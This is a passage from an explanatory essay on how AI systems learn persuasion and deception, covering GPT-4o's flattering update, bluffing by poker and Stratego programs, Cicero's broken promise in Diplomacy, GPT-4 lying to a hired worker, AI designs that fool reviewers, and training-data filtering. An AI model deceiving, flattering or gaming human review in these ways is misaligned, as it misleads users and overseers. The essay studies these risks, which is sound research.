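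A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in late April 2025 that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It withdrew the update within days. The company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Automated tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

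This is the clearest public evidence that a leading developer has trained a model on users' reactions. It is also evidence that such feedback can noticeably change how a model treats people, though the update included several other changes, so the ratings may not be the only cause. The update came about a month after the version of GPT-4o that did so well in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether users' ratings also helped make that version persuasive.

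Chai Research, a smaller company that runs an app for chatting with AI characters, has gone further. In 2023, Robert Irvine and colleagues there reported training a reward model on signs of users' engagement and using it, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, to choose among several possible replies. In trials on the app, conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. These changes are much larger than those in political opinion, perhaps because it is easier to keep a willing user talking than to change someone's mind.

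Otherwise, developers say little about how they use people's reactions. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, but this training could involve anything from learning facts and style to rewarding replies that users liked. None of the signals that OpenAI or Chai described records whether a user's opinion changed. A shopping assistant would provide a more direct signal of persuasion, because the company can see whether the customer bought the product.

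## How much human data deception requires

Chatbots learn from text written by people and then from users' ratings. But some AI systems that learned without any human data can mislead strong human players in games. Comparing these systems with ones that learned from human games or the web helps show what human data contributes.

Deceiving someone takes several abilities, and an AI may need different data to learn each one. It has to recognize that hiding something would be useful, choose a false message, make it believable to that particular person, and keep the story consistent afterwards.

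### Bluffing with no human data

A bluff in poker is a bet on a hand that will probably lose, made in the hope that the opponent will fold (give up the hand). A player can work out that a bluff is worth making by arithmetic alone, even though bluffing looks like psychology.

Ana and Ben are playing for a $10 pot. Ana draws a card that is equally likely to win or lose, and only she sees it. She can bet $10 or show the card to settle who takes the pot. If she bets, Ben can fold and leave her the pot, or call, which means matching her $10 and seeing her card. Ana always bets when she has a winning card. The table shows how much she makes per hand on average.

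| Ana bluffs with | Ben always folds | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| None of her losing cards | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Half of her losing cards | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| All of her losing cards | $10.00 | $5.00 |

If Ana never bluffs, Ben should fold whenever she bets, and she makes $5. If she always bluffs, he should always call, and she again makes $5. If she bluffs with a fraction *b* of her losing cards, she makes 5 + 5*b* dollars when he folds and 10 − 5*b* when he calls. The two amounts are equal when *b* is one half, so she makes $7.50 whatever Ben does.

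Ana doesn't need to know anything about Ben to play this way, and a computer can find the strategy by playing against itself. If one copy of a program folds too often, the other makes money by bluffing, so it bluffs more. Calling then becomes more profitable, so the first copy calls more and the bluffs start to lose money. Averaged over many hands, the two copies settle at the rates in the middle row.

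Brown and Sandholm used a method of this kind to build Pluribus, which plays six-player Texas hold'em (*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, 2019). Pluribus started by playing at random. After each practice hand, it calculated how much better or worse every other choice would have done, and made the better choices more likely. This computing took eight days and cost about $144, roughly a thousandth of the estimated cost of the conversations behind Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model.

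Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in winnings, then played Pluribus, five at a time, for 10,000 hands. Pluribus won about five big blinds (compulsory opening stakes) per hundred hands, which Brown and Sandholm consider a very high rate against such players. It used the same strategy against all of them, without learning their habits.

Self-play can also find bluffs that people don't use. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the two-player program Libratus beat champions in 2017 with aggressive "overbets" that weren't then part of top-level play. Ana's game suggests why large bets can work. If she can bet $20 into the $10 pot, she should bluff with two thirds of her losing cards, and she makes $8.33 per hand instead of $7.50. A program that only imitated professionals of the time would have had few such bets to copy.

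Bluffing also doesn't depend on one particular way of learning. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) compared two very different algorithms in a small version of poker, and both learned to bluff.

It is debatable whether this is deception. Ben can know that one in three of Ana's bets is a bluff and still do no better, like the customers of the car dealer who recommends some bad cars. Noam Brown told Popular Science that the goal is for Pluribus to be unpredictable, because if it bet only on good hands, opponents would fold every time.

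The board game Stratego has clearer cases. Two players each arrange 40 pieces whose ranks the other can't see. A higher-ranked piece captures a lower one, except that the weak Spy beats the 10, the strongest piece, if the Spy attacks. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a system trained by self-play. In one game, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with a 2, as if the 2 were its 10. The opponent brought up its Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its 10 as if it were a weak piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8.

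DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong players online. It has no separate component for estimating what the opponent has or thinks. Its network may have learned to estimate this anyway, but only by playing against copies of itself. People contributed a little, because a former world champion helped the developers find weaknesses in successive versions.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a later system that did better with even less help. It trained by self-play for a few thousand dollars, then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer could study its play over three weeks, and Ataraxos couldn't adapt to his. A machine can therefore learn to mislead even an expert who knows it is a machine and has time to look for patterns in its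 play.

### Why self-play fails when players need allies

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a strategy that does well against any opponent will also do well against people. This isn't guaranteed in games where players need each other's help.

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War, in which seven players compete for territory and need allies to do well. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a system called DORA by self-play on versions of the game without conversation. In the two-player version, it was better than any human. In the seven-player version, six copies of DORA easily beat one program trained on human games, but a single copy did badly against six such programs because it had learned customs that only its own copies shared.

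To lie to people in words, an AI needs to learn from them how they use language, because that use gives sentences their meaning. Programs that invent a language through self-play can cooperate well in it, but people can't understand it. Poker is different because a bet gets its meaning from how the player usually bets, so self-play can produce both the signal and the bluff.

An early experiment found that learning a language doesn't teach a system how people react. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis and colleagues trained models to divide books, hats and balls with a partner who valued the items differently. Models rewarded for good deals learned to feign interest in an item worthless to them so they could later "compromise" by giving it up.

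These models had practised on a simulated partner, which tended to give in when a model rephrased the same demand every turn. People were more likely to walk away, even though this left them with nothing. Practising on the simulation was enough for the models to learn that pretending works, but not to learn when a person would lose patience.

More recent practice partners may be just as accommodating. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used the same game, and 99.8% of its 3,372 dialogues between AI agents ended in agreement.

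### What Cicero learned from human players

Meta's Cicero, announced in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate in private, then all move at once, and don't have to keep their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text. They trained it further on 12.9 million messages from their records of 125,261 human games, 40,408 of which included conversation. A player who sent and received messages at Cicero's rate would need about 44,000 games to see that many, or nine years of playing day and night.

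A separate planning program chose the moves. It predicted what each player would do, partly from what they had said, and looked for Cicero's best reply. To avoid DORA's problem, its self-play training penalized it for straying too far from how people play. The language model then wrote messages to fit the planned moves, and filters threw out messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or hurt Cicero's prospects.

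Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who weren't told they were facing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Cicero's victories are weak evidence that it was good at influencing people, because it is unclear how much talking contributed to them. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had copies of Cicero play each other with and without messages. The most useful form of communication gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), which could easily be chance, while playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Communication could matter more in games with people.

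### The dispute over whether Cicero deceived

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reviewed records of its games and called it "an expert liar". In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

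The forum post *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* takes a position in between, describing Cicero as honest in the sense that its messages are meant to convey its actual plan, though it can leave things out and change its plan mid-conversation. Park and colleagues reply that a change of plan can't explain the promise to England, since Cicero had already agreed with Germany on the attack.

Cicero's design is another possible explanation. Its messages followed its planner's choices only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model based them on moves a human player would likely make. Cicero could therefore promise something its planner had never chosen, simply because people make such promises. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted the plan also caught only about two thirds of them.

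The promise to England still counts as deception if deception means causing a false belief to achieve a goal, because it misled England and Cicero screened its messages for their effect on its chances of winning. The girlfriend message is a more doubtful case. Park and colleagues suggest that the story may have increased the other player's trust, but the planner planned only moves on the board. The language model was probably just producing the sort of excuse a person would give.

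A few striking transcripts can't show how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 more games between Cicero and experienced players who knew that some of their opponents were bots. Cicero won 20. The table compares the messages that Cicero and human players sent to humans.

| | From Cicero | From humans |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
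| Successful attempts at persuasion | 10.9% | 21.1% |

An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a move the sender had suggested and the recipient hadn't planned before they talked. People were about twice as good at this as Cicero, and they broke their word about twice as often.

The figures for broken commitments are rough. Half of the messages the software flagged were false positives, and it looked only for specific moves that a player had promised and not made. It would have missed a false offer of alliance or the false claim about a girlfriend. But even if Cicero's true rate is several times as high, people believed it less than they believed each other, so "expert liar" is a poor description.

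### Lying learned from web text

Language models can lie without training on a particular game. In 2024, Thilo Hagendorff published tests of whether models could create false beliefs in others. According to Keller and Eisenmann, a late version of GPT-3 failed even in simple scenarios, while GPT-4 succeeded. GPT-4 deceived 99.16% of the time in the simple scenarios, according to PeerJ. Keller and Eisenmann say it is unclear whether the improvement came from larger models, more text to memorise or newer training methods.

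Later comparisons haven't settled this. In the murder game Hoodwinked, killers controlled by GPT-4 got away with it more often than those controlled by smaller models. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reviews a test of 11 models in which the larger ones tended to show more deceptive intent and succeed more often. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, cites evidence that larger models are better at concealing lies but not necessarily more honest. Size may well help, but as with belief tracking, comparing finished models can't separate its effect from the effects of training text or post-training.

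The results of this year's studies of social games depend on what they measured. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) collected 35 games of Mafia, in which a few players are secretly killers, and concluded that language models lie better than people. But the models were playing with other models, so the study doesn't show that they would fool human players.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) had language models play 1,100 games of Among Us, where hidden impostors have to deflect suspicion. The models mostly equivocated rather than lied outright. They equivocated more under pressure from other players, but it rarely helped them win. They seem to have learned from text how people talk when hiding something, but not which statements would help them win.

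Playing a game can teach an AI deception skills that it doesn't learn from text. Keller and Eisenmann describe a system for playing Werewolf that combined GPT-4 with a separate program, trained by rewards, that chose its actions. In the deceptive role, the system won as often as people did. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a program called Solly by self-play on a simplified version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game for several players. Solly reached the level of elite human players and beat leading language models. Those models had almost certainly been trained on far more text about bluffing than any poker professional has read, but that evidently wasn't enough to make them good at it.

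### Which parts of the skill need people

A system can learn the value of concealment without human data if a computer can simulate the situation and score the result. In one game, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9 but did not consider the move. Perolat and colleagues think this was because the capture would have revealed the 9. Nobody had given DeepNash a rule that keeping a piece hidden can be worth more than capturing one. Outside games, though, the value of a secret depends on what people will do if they find out, and simulating that requires data about people. Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game needed 2,320 human decisions, and a marriage or a business deal would presumably need far more.

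To choose a false message in words, a model needs to know a human language, but perhaps not much more. A model that can say it wants an item in a negotiation can also say so when it doesn't, and rewarding it for good deals is enough to teach it when to lie. Young children similarly tell simple lies soon after they learn to speak.

Consistency seems to depend less on the amount of human data than on keeping track of the situation. Bakhtin and colleagues trained three versions of a language model on the same human games of Diplomacy, then had experts check messages written for 126 situations. When the model was given only the conversation, 76% of its messages were consistent with the planned moves. This rose to 83% when it was also given the board, and to 93% when it was given the planned moves.

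Lying is harder than this, because a false story has to fit what the listener knows rather than what the liar is actually planning. Children can tell lies years before they can maintain them, and some language models that pass false belief tests still lose track of who moved what. Equivocating, as the models did in Among Us, is one way to avoid the problem, because vague answers are hard to contradict.

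Being believed is the part of deception that most clearly requires data about people. Training on 12.9 million messages taught Cicero to write like a Diplomacy player, but not to earn other players' trust. Although it broke fewer commitments than the human players did, they suspected it of lying twice as often. Their suspicion may have come partly from knowing that bots were playing, since most of them could identify Cicero by the end.

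Deceiving strangers who aren't suspicious may take little skill. In the same 24 games, people marked 45 of their messages to one another as lies, and the recipients spotted only five. GPT-4 also deceived one person who had reason to be suspicious. In a test before its 2023 release, it needed a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and persuaded the worker to help by claiming to have a vision impairment. Web text is full of plausible excuses like this one.

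It is still unknown how much more data an AI would need to deceive a wary person who knows it well. None of these experiments gave otherwise identical systems different amounts of human data and compared how well they lied to people.

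## Whether withholding social data would delay manipulation

Knowing people well makes it easier to deceive them, so some researchers have proposed keeping data about people out of AI training. A system that had never learned how people think might still design a bridge or prove a theorem, but it would probably struggle to manipulate anyone.

### The case for systems that know little about people

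In the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that researchers should put more effort into AI designs that work without a model of people. Most plans for safe AI give the system such a model, because they have it learn what people want from what they say, do and approve of.

One of their reasons is that knowledge of people makes an AI's work harder to check. In their example, engineers want an AI to design a transit system for a new city. They first test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. Those designs probably are good if the AI has information only about tracks, tunnels and timetables. But if it also has information about what engineers look for, it may have produced designs that pass inspection without being good.

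Suppose the system produces 100 designs and half of them are sound. The engineers approve 45 of the sound designs and 5 of the unsound ones, so 90% of the approved designs are sound. A system that has learned which flaws the engineers miss could produce unsound designs with only those flaws. If the engineers then approve 45 of the unsound designs along with 45 of the sound ones, only half of the approved designs are sound, the same share as before the review.

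Training a system to win approval is enough to make it fool people, even if it has no intention of doing so, just as studying past exam papers can raise a student's marks without teaching the subject. Even if a system knows little about people, engineers who keep adjusting it until its designs look right may end up choosing designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker in this case.

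They also argue that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict what people will overlook could use the same knowledge to hide something from them, so a small mistake in building it could have much worse results. Predicting people and manipulating them aren't quite the same ability, as Dana's solar-panel transcripts showed, but getting from one to the other may take as little as asking one question.

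In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of the idea called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these subjects and inspect its inner workings to check that its reasoning was limited to those problems.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed such plans with Garrabrant in 2021 and doubted that they would work. He thought that how much a system needs to know about people depends mostly on its job. Physics requires little of this knowledge, while marketing requires a great deal, so he was happy to see developers favour physics. But many useful jobs involve people, and a system can learn to reason far more easily by studying human examples than by starting from nothing. Developers have mostly relied on human examples since then.

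Shah's other objection is that withholding social data could weaken oversight. People can supervise a system by checking only its results, or they can also correct its reasoning. Correcting its reasoning should make it safer, but the corrections reveal a lot about the people who make them. A developer who withholds corrections to keep that information from the system may end up with one that reasons in ways nobody understands. Shah also thought a system far more intelligent than people could learn about them quickly if it had a reason to.

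Garrabrant agreed that the plan was a long shot but thought it deserved more attention. His main reason had changed by then. He thought researchers might eventually be able to tell whether a system is thinking about people at all, but he was much less hopeful that they could distinguish harmless thoughts about people from manipulative ones. If he is right, a system with no need to think about people would be easier to monitor, even if it had picked up a few facts about them.

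An AI trained without social data would certainly still learn something about people. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it. A train timetable with extra services at eight in the morning shows when people go to work. In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to relying on "security through obscurity", where safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. He preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood people well.

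Such leaks are a serious problem for a plan that needs complete ignorance, but they matter less if the aim is only to delay manipulation, because knowing when people commute tells an AI little about how to win a widower's trust.

### Banning the science of influence

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, published in the magazine Noema, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes a narrower ban. He calls for "datarails", legal limits on training data. He would exclude research in neuroscience and behavioural economics, including work on framing (how the wording of a choice affects what people pick) and loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain). He would allow exceptions for specialised medical and educational systems, with barriers between educational tools and other AI programs.

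Governments could enforce the ban by requiring companies to document their filtering and hand over random samples of training data, and by paying hackers to find banned knowledge in finished models. Skladany accepts that an AI might work out people's weaknesses by reading ordinary conversation, but says this doesn't excuse companies from acting now.

Withholding research on human weaknesses would delay manipulation more if models had difficulty rediscovering those weaknesses from other text. A model that has read a million advertisements ending "don't miss out" has plenty of evidence that people dislike losing things, even if it has read no economics. Swindlers exploited these weaknesses for centuries before anyone studied them in experiments. Withholding the research would also make models worse at explaining sales tricks to worried customers.

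Skladany cites Chinese censors, who remove discussion of the Tiananmen Square protests from the internet, as evidence that such filtering is possible. But loss aversion is harder to filter than a single event with a name, a place and a date, because it appears in any story about a man who won't sell his father's house.

### Removing a technical subject

Experiments show that developers can keep a model fairly ignorant of a technical subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep them from gaining knowledge related to biological weapons. For safety, they tested the models with questions about relatively harmless topics that an attacker would also need to understand.

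The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen", which was about 8% of documents in the main stage of pretraining. A less strict version used a small language model to restore some of the flagged documents in the last stage. Running that filter took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. Researchers used a classifier that scored how harmful each document was to remove text that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

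In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from training data as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding individual tokens. Hiding tokens can remove a remark about salmonella from an article about growing vegetables and keep the rest.

| Study | Effect on the chosen subject | Other losses |
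|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Fell to chance when the model had to judge each answer separately | None observed |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | None significant |
| Rathi and Radford, hiding tokens | Fell to about chance on two sets of medical exam questions | Slightly worse at biology |

Anthropic's result was modest, but the model still lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Such models may also start with so little knowledge of weapons that there isn't much to remove.

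How long a filtered model stays ignorant depends on how it is trained afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps, on up to 305 million tokens about the biology they had filtered out, and the models resisted relearning it throughout. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Rathi and Radford found that restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after their best filter as after one of the leading methods for removing knowledge from a finished model. Chen and colleagues didn't test relearning.

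Giving the model the information directly is much easier. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a research abstract containing the answer, it answered about as well as an unfiltered one, because it could still read and use the facts that the filter had removed from its training data.

Someone who wants to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology also has to find good text about it. O'Brien and colleagues think this could be the main obstacle, and they note that their documents and tests on biology and other dangerous subjects cost more than $200,000 to create. Social knowledge lacks this obstacle, because anyone who wants to teach a model about jealousy and fraud can download thousands of novels.

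### Why social knowledge is harder to remove

No published study appears to have removed social, psychological or manipulative text from pretraining and then tested how well the model persuades people. The closest experiments removed related data or tested something easier.

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) investigated what a model learns from novels by training two copies of BERT, a small language model that Google designed to fill in missing words. One copy learned from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels.

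The copy trained without novels guessed 54% of the missing words in unfamiliar novels, compared with 66% for the copy trained with them. It did slightly better on Wikipedia as a whole, with 65% against 63%. But even on Wikipedia, training on novels helped with words such as "you", "she", "know" and "want". Roland and So looked at 50 passages from novels where this training had helped most. All of them had several characters talking, thinking or touching one another.

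Novels therefore seem to teach a model something about how people interact. But much of the 12-point gap could come from style, since phrases like "clenched his jaw" are more common in novels than in encyclopedias. The model without novels still guessed more than half of the words correctly, so training text without fiction still contains a lot about people. Roland and So didn't test either copy on false beliefs or persuasion.

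Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained billion-parameter models on different selections of web pages. Training on the pages a classifier rated most educational gave a score of 47.9% on Social IQa, a multiple-choice test about social situations, compared with 49.9% for a random selection. Guessing would give about 33%. Each model learned from 29 billion tokens chosen from a pool of 200 billion, so even a strong preference for educational text barely affected what the models knew about social life.

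That selection increased the share of pages about politics and history, which contain a lot about how people behave, although it wasn't meant to remove such material. This is evidence that training a model on serious material wouldn't by itself keep it naive about people. A textbook account of the French Revolution, for example, describes ambition, fear, broken promises and crowds who believed false rumours.

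A filter for social text would face several difficulties that a biology filter mostly avoids, starting with deciding what to look for. Few documents mention pathogens more than once unless they discuss biology, but words such as "think", "want" and "sorry" appear in all kinds of writing. Removing every document that contains them would remove most writing by or about people.

Social knowledge is also repeated in many places. *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider* (2024) examined how a language model's answers changed without government websites. Answers about how different welfare schemes interact got worse. Answers about mental health support hardly changed, because news articles and forums cover the same topic. Even more sources cover how to comfort a friend or get out of an invitation.

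A model can also learn a lot from small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Social information can be scattered in the same way, as when a gardening blog mentions a neighbour who pretends to like the author's marrows. Hiding individual tokens would catch more of these fragments than dropping whole documents, but someone would first have to decide which tokens are social.

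Rathi and Radford's best medical classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they added more errors at random, the filter became much less effective. In Chen and colleagues' study, adding a second classifier that had done better on artificial documents slightly raised the model's score on weapons questions, which the filtering was meant to lower. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from artificial ones and that a prompt can't easily define what counts as harmful. Manipulation would be even harder to define, because the same sentence can be a kind reminder or a guilt trip.

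Results for abusive text are another reason to be cautious about filtering. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) found that filtering harmful text out of the training data made a model less likely to produce it and only marginally worse on standard tests. But O'Brien and colleagues discuss two later studies in which models trained without harmful text, and then given safety training, were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour. They suggest that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents and poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness.

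Manipulation involves both specific facts and general skills. How a particular pension scam works is a specific fact, and a filter might remove it. Noticing that someone is lonely and turning the conversation towards money is closer to a general skill, which a model could learn from millions of ordinary passages. Filtering would probably remove a model's knowledge of particular scams but not its ability to invent one.

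A model may gain some of its skill at manipulation without social data. It can learn to bluff through self-play, and it may learn part of belief tracking from maps and programs. A filter can't remove that part without also making the model bad at working with maps and programs.

### How long the delay might last

If a filter did work, we could estimate how long it would take for growth in training data to cancel its effect. Suppose a filter divides the amount of usable social data by *k*, and developers train on *g* times as much text each year. After *t* years, the filtered data has grown by a factor of *gᵗ*. It is back to the original amount when *gᵗ* = *k*, which gives:

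delay in years = log *k* / log *g*

A filter that removes 99% of social text has *k* = 100. If training data triples each year, the delay is log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2 years. The table shows the delay for other filters and growth rates.

| Social text removed | Data grows 1.5 times a year | Data doubles each year | Data triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
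| 99% | 11.4 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 99.9% | 17.0 years | 10.0 years | 6.3 years |

Each tenfold cut in the social data that gets past the filter adds the same number of years to the delay, even though going from 99% to 99.9% removal is probably much harder than going from 90% to 99%. The growth rates are assumptions, and the delay could be much longer than four years if developers run short of new text.

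The medical experiment gives a rough check on these figures. With individual tokens hidden, Rathi and Radford's largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Dropping whole documents was equivalent to using one thirtieth. In these experiments, larger models got proportionally more text, so tripling the text meant about nine times as much computation:

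Hiding tokens: log 7,000 / log 9 ≈ 4.0 years

Dropping documents: log 30 / log 9 ≈ 1.5 years

The better filter therefore put the model about as far behind as the 99% filter in the example. The 7,000 figure seems to be an extrapolation, because the smallest model trained should have used about 1/900 as much computation as the largest. The filter also became more effective as models grew, so a filtered model would fall further behind over time instead of staying four years behind. But medical text has its own vocabulary and is fairly easy to recognise. A filter for social text would probably do worse, and nobody has measured how much worse.

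The bigger problem with the formula is that it assumes a model starts with only just enough social data. If the model starts with far more than it needs, even a large cut may have no effect. Removing 99% of a trillion social tokens would leave 10 billion tokens, or 7.5 billion words. That is about 340 times the 22 million words of any kind that a child has heard by the age of five. To bring the model down to the child's total, the filter would have to remove 99.997% of the social text.

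Today's models learn much less from each word than children do. Pythia still scored no better than chance on stories about false beliefs after 224 billion words of mixed text, so a similar model might well fail with 7.5 billion words about people. The filter would then delay manipulation, but only until someone found a more efficient training method, and one as efficient as a child could end the delay at once.

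People's conversations with the filtered model would also provide new social data. ChatGPT had half a billion weekly users in early 2025. If that many people each wrote 100 words in a week, they would produce 50 billion words, nearly seven times as much as the 99% filter would leave. Training on these conversations would undo the filter, and they would be unusually informative because they show how people respond to the model itself.

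Even without training the model further, a user could paste a sales manual or a target's emails into the prompt. The biology experiments suggest that a filtered model might use this information well, since the filtered model in those experiments could answer questions about a research abstract it had just been given. But using a manual on a real person is harder than answering questions about it. A model with little social knowledge might follow the script and fail to notice that the customer had become suspicious.

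A filter delays only the developers who use it. If four companies filter and a fifth doesn't, manipulators can go to the fifth. Outsiders would also struggle to tell which company that was. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that leading companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". OpenAI, however, says it filtered the pretraining data of one openly released model for harmful content, particularly content about dangerous biology.

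Filtering out biology text is an easier decision for a company because few customers miss it. A company that removed most text about people would have a much worse product than its competitors for writing emails, teaching children or handling complaints. Skladany suggests that foreign companies would comply with an American ban to keep access to American customers, but he thinks the current administration is unlikely to impose one.

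### Withholding feedback instead

Developers could instead let a model read about people but never train it on whether it changed someone's mind or behaviour. This restriction is much easier to define. Social text is already spread across the internet, whereas records of how people responded to a model's arguments exist only if somebody collects them. A developer can decide not to collect them, or leave them out of training, without classifying trillions of tokens.

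Withholding only data on how a model's messages affect people would also reduce its usefulness less than withholding all social data. A model doesn't need data on which of its messages influenced voters to translate a letter or explain a tax form. It would still understand a user's feelings, and people could still correct its reasoning, so most of Shah's objections wouldn't apply.

Withholding feedback would prevent only small gains over what models can already do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the reward model added less than one percentage point of persuasion for the leading companies' models and just over two for open ones.

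The same experiments allow a very rough comparison with withholding text. Ten times as much computation in pretraining added 1.59 points. Suppose a social filter worked as well as the medical ones and reduced persuasion as much as the equivalent loss of computation:

Hiding tokens: log₁₀ 7,000 × 1.59 ≈ 6.1 points

Dropping documents: log₁₀ 30 × 1.59 ≈ 2.3 points

The leading companies' models averaged 9.8 points, so the better filter would remove more than half of their effect. This probably overstates the filter's effect on political persuasion, because the filtered model could still supply plenty of facts about policy, and supplying facts worked best. But a model trained on almost no text about people might be unable to hold a normal conversation, and would then persuade hardly anyone. Either way, social text matters more than feedback and is much harder to remove.

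Feedback could matter more outside short political conversations. Someone who wants to exploit a lonely person over several months needs to know which approaches build trust and which cause alarm, and few people write this down accurately. A system that learned from thousands of such relationships could discover tactics that no book describes. Nobody has published an experiment on this, so the benefit of withholding this feedback is uncertain but could be large.

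A political campaign could replace withheld feedback by taking an open model and paying people to talk with it. This would cost a few hundred thousand dollars at the scale Hackenburg and colleagues used. Rathi and Radford found that most of a filter's effect comes early in training, so the original developer could restore withheld text by retraining a filtered model fairly cheaply. A rule against training on persuasion would mainly restrain large companies, which have the most users to learn from.

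A ban on persuasion feedback would also need clear limits. Users' thumbs-up ratings help a company find wrong answers, but they can also teach a model to flatter, as OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o seems to have shown. People who run a program to help smokers quit have a good reason to learn which messages work. Rewarding a shopping assistant for sales would also count as training on persuasion, even if the company doesn't see it that way. Regulators could ask companies which outcomes they reward, which would be a much shorter list than everything in a model's training data.

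## How forecasts of AI persuasion and deception have held up

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted in October 2023 that he expected AI to achieve superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, quotes the post as a sign that worry about persuasive AI extends to the industry's leaders. Although Altman predicted which ability would come first, his forecast is hard to score because he didn't give a date or say which people AI would have to outperform, or what it would have to persuade anyone of.

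In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that luck decides much of the outcome in both tasks and that people already do about as well as anyone could, but acknowledged that it was unclear how much to allow for people's limited patience.

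They included self-interest because earlier tests had mostly left it out. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study that they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could give a £20 bonus to charity. Many people give to charity gladly, so neither test shows whether an AI could talk someone into harming their own interests.

In *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 15% chance that OpenAI would report a model that scored "High" or above on persuasion, before any safeguards, by the end of 2025. They tried to avoid vague wording by relying on OpenAI's own grades, but in April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it grades this way, so the answer no longer depended on what its models could do.

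More recent statements are also hard to score. Elon Musk posted in October 2026 that "super persuasive super intelligences" would win over many people, possibly including him. He thus placed extreme persuasion at the same time as superintelligence, while Altman had expected it well before.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, estimates that AI currently falls somewhere between the median person and the median professional when persuasion includes everything from sales and diplomacy to deception and building relationships. If that is right, Altman's forecast has come true only for some kinds of persuasion.

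### Open conversations about policy

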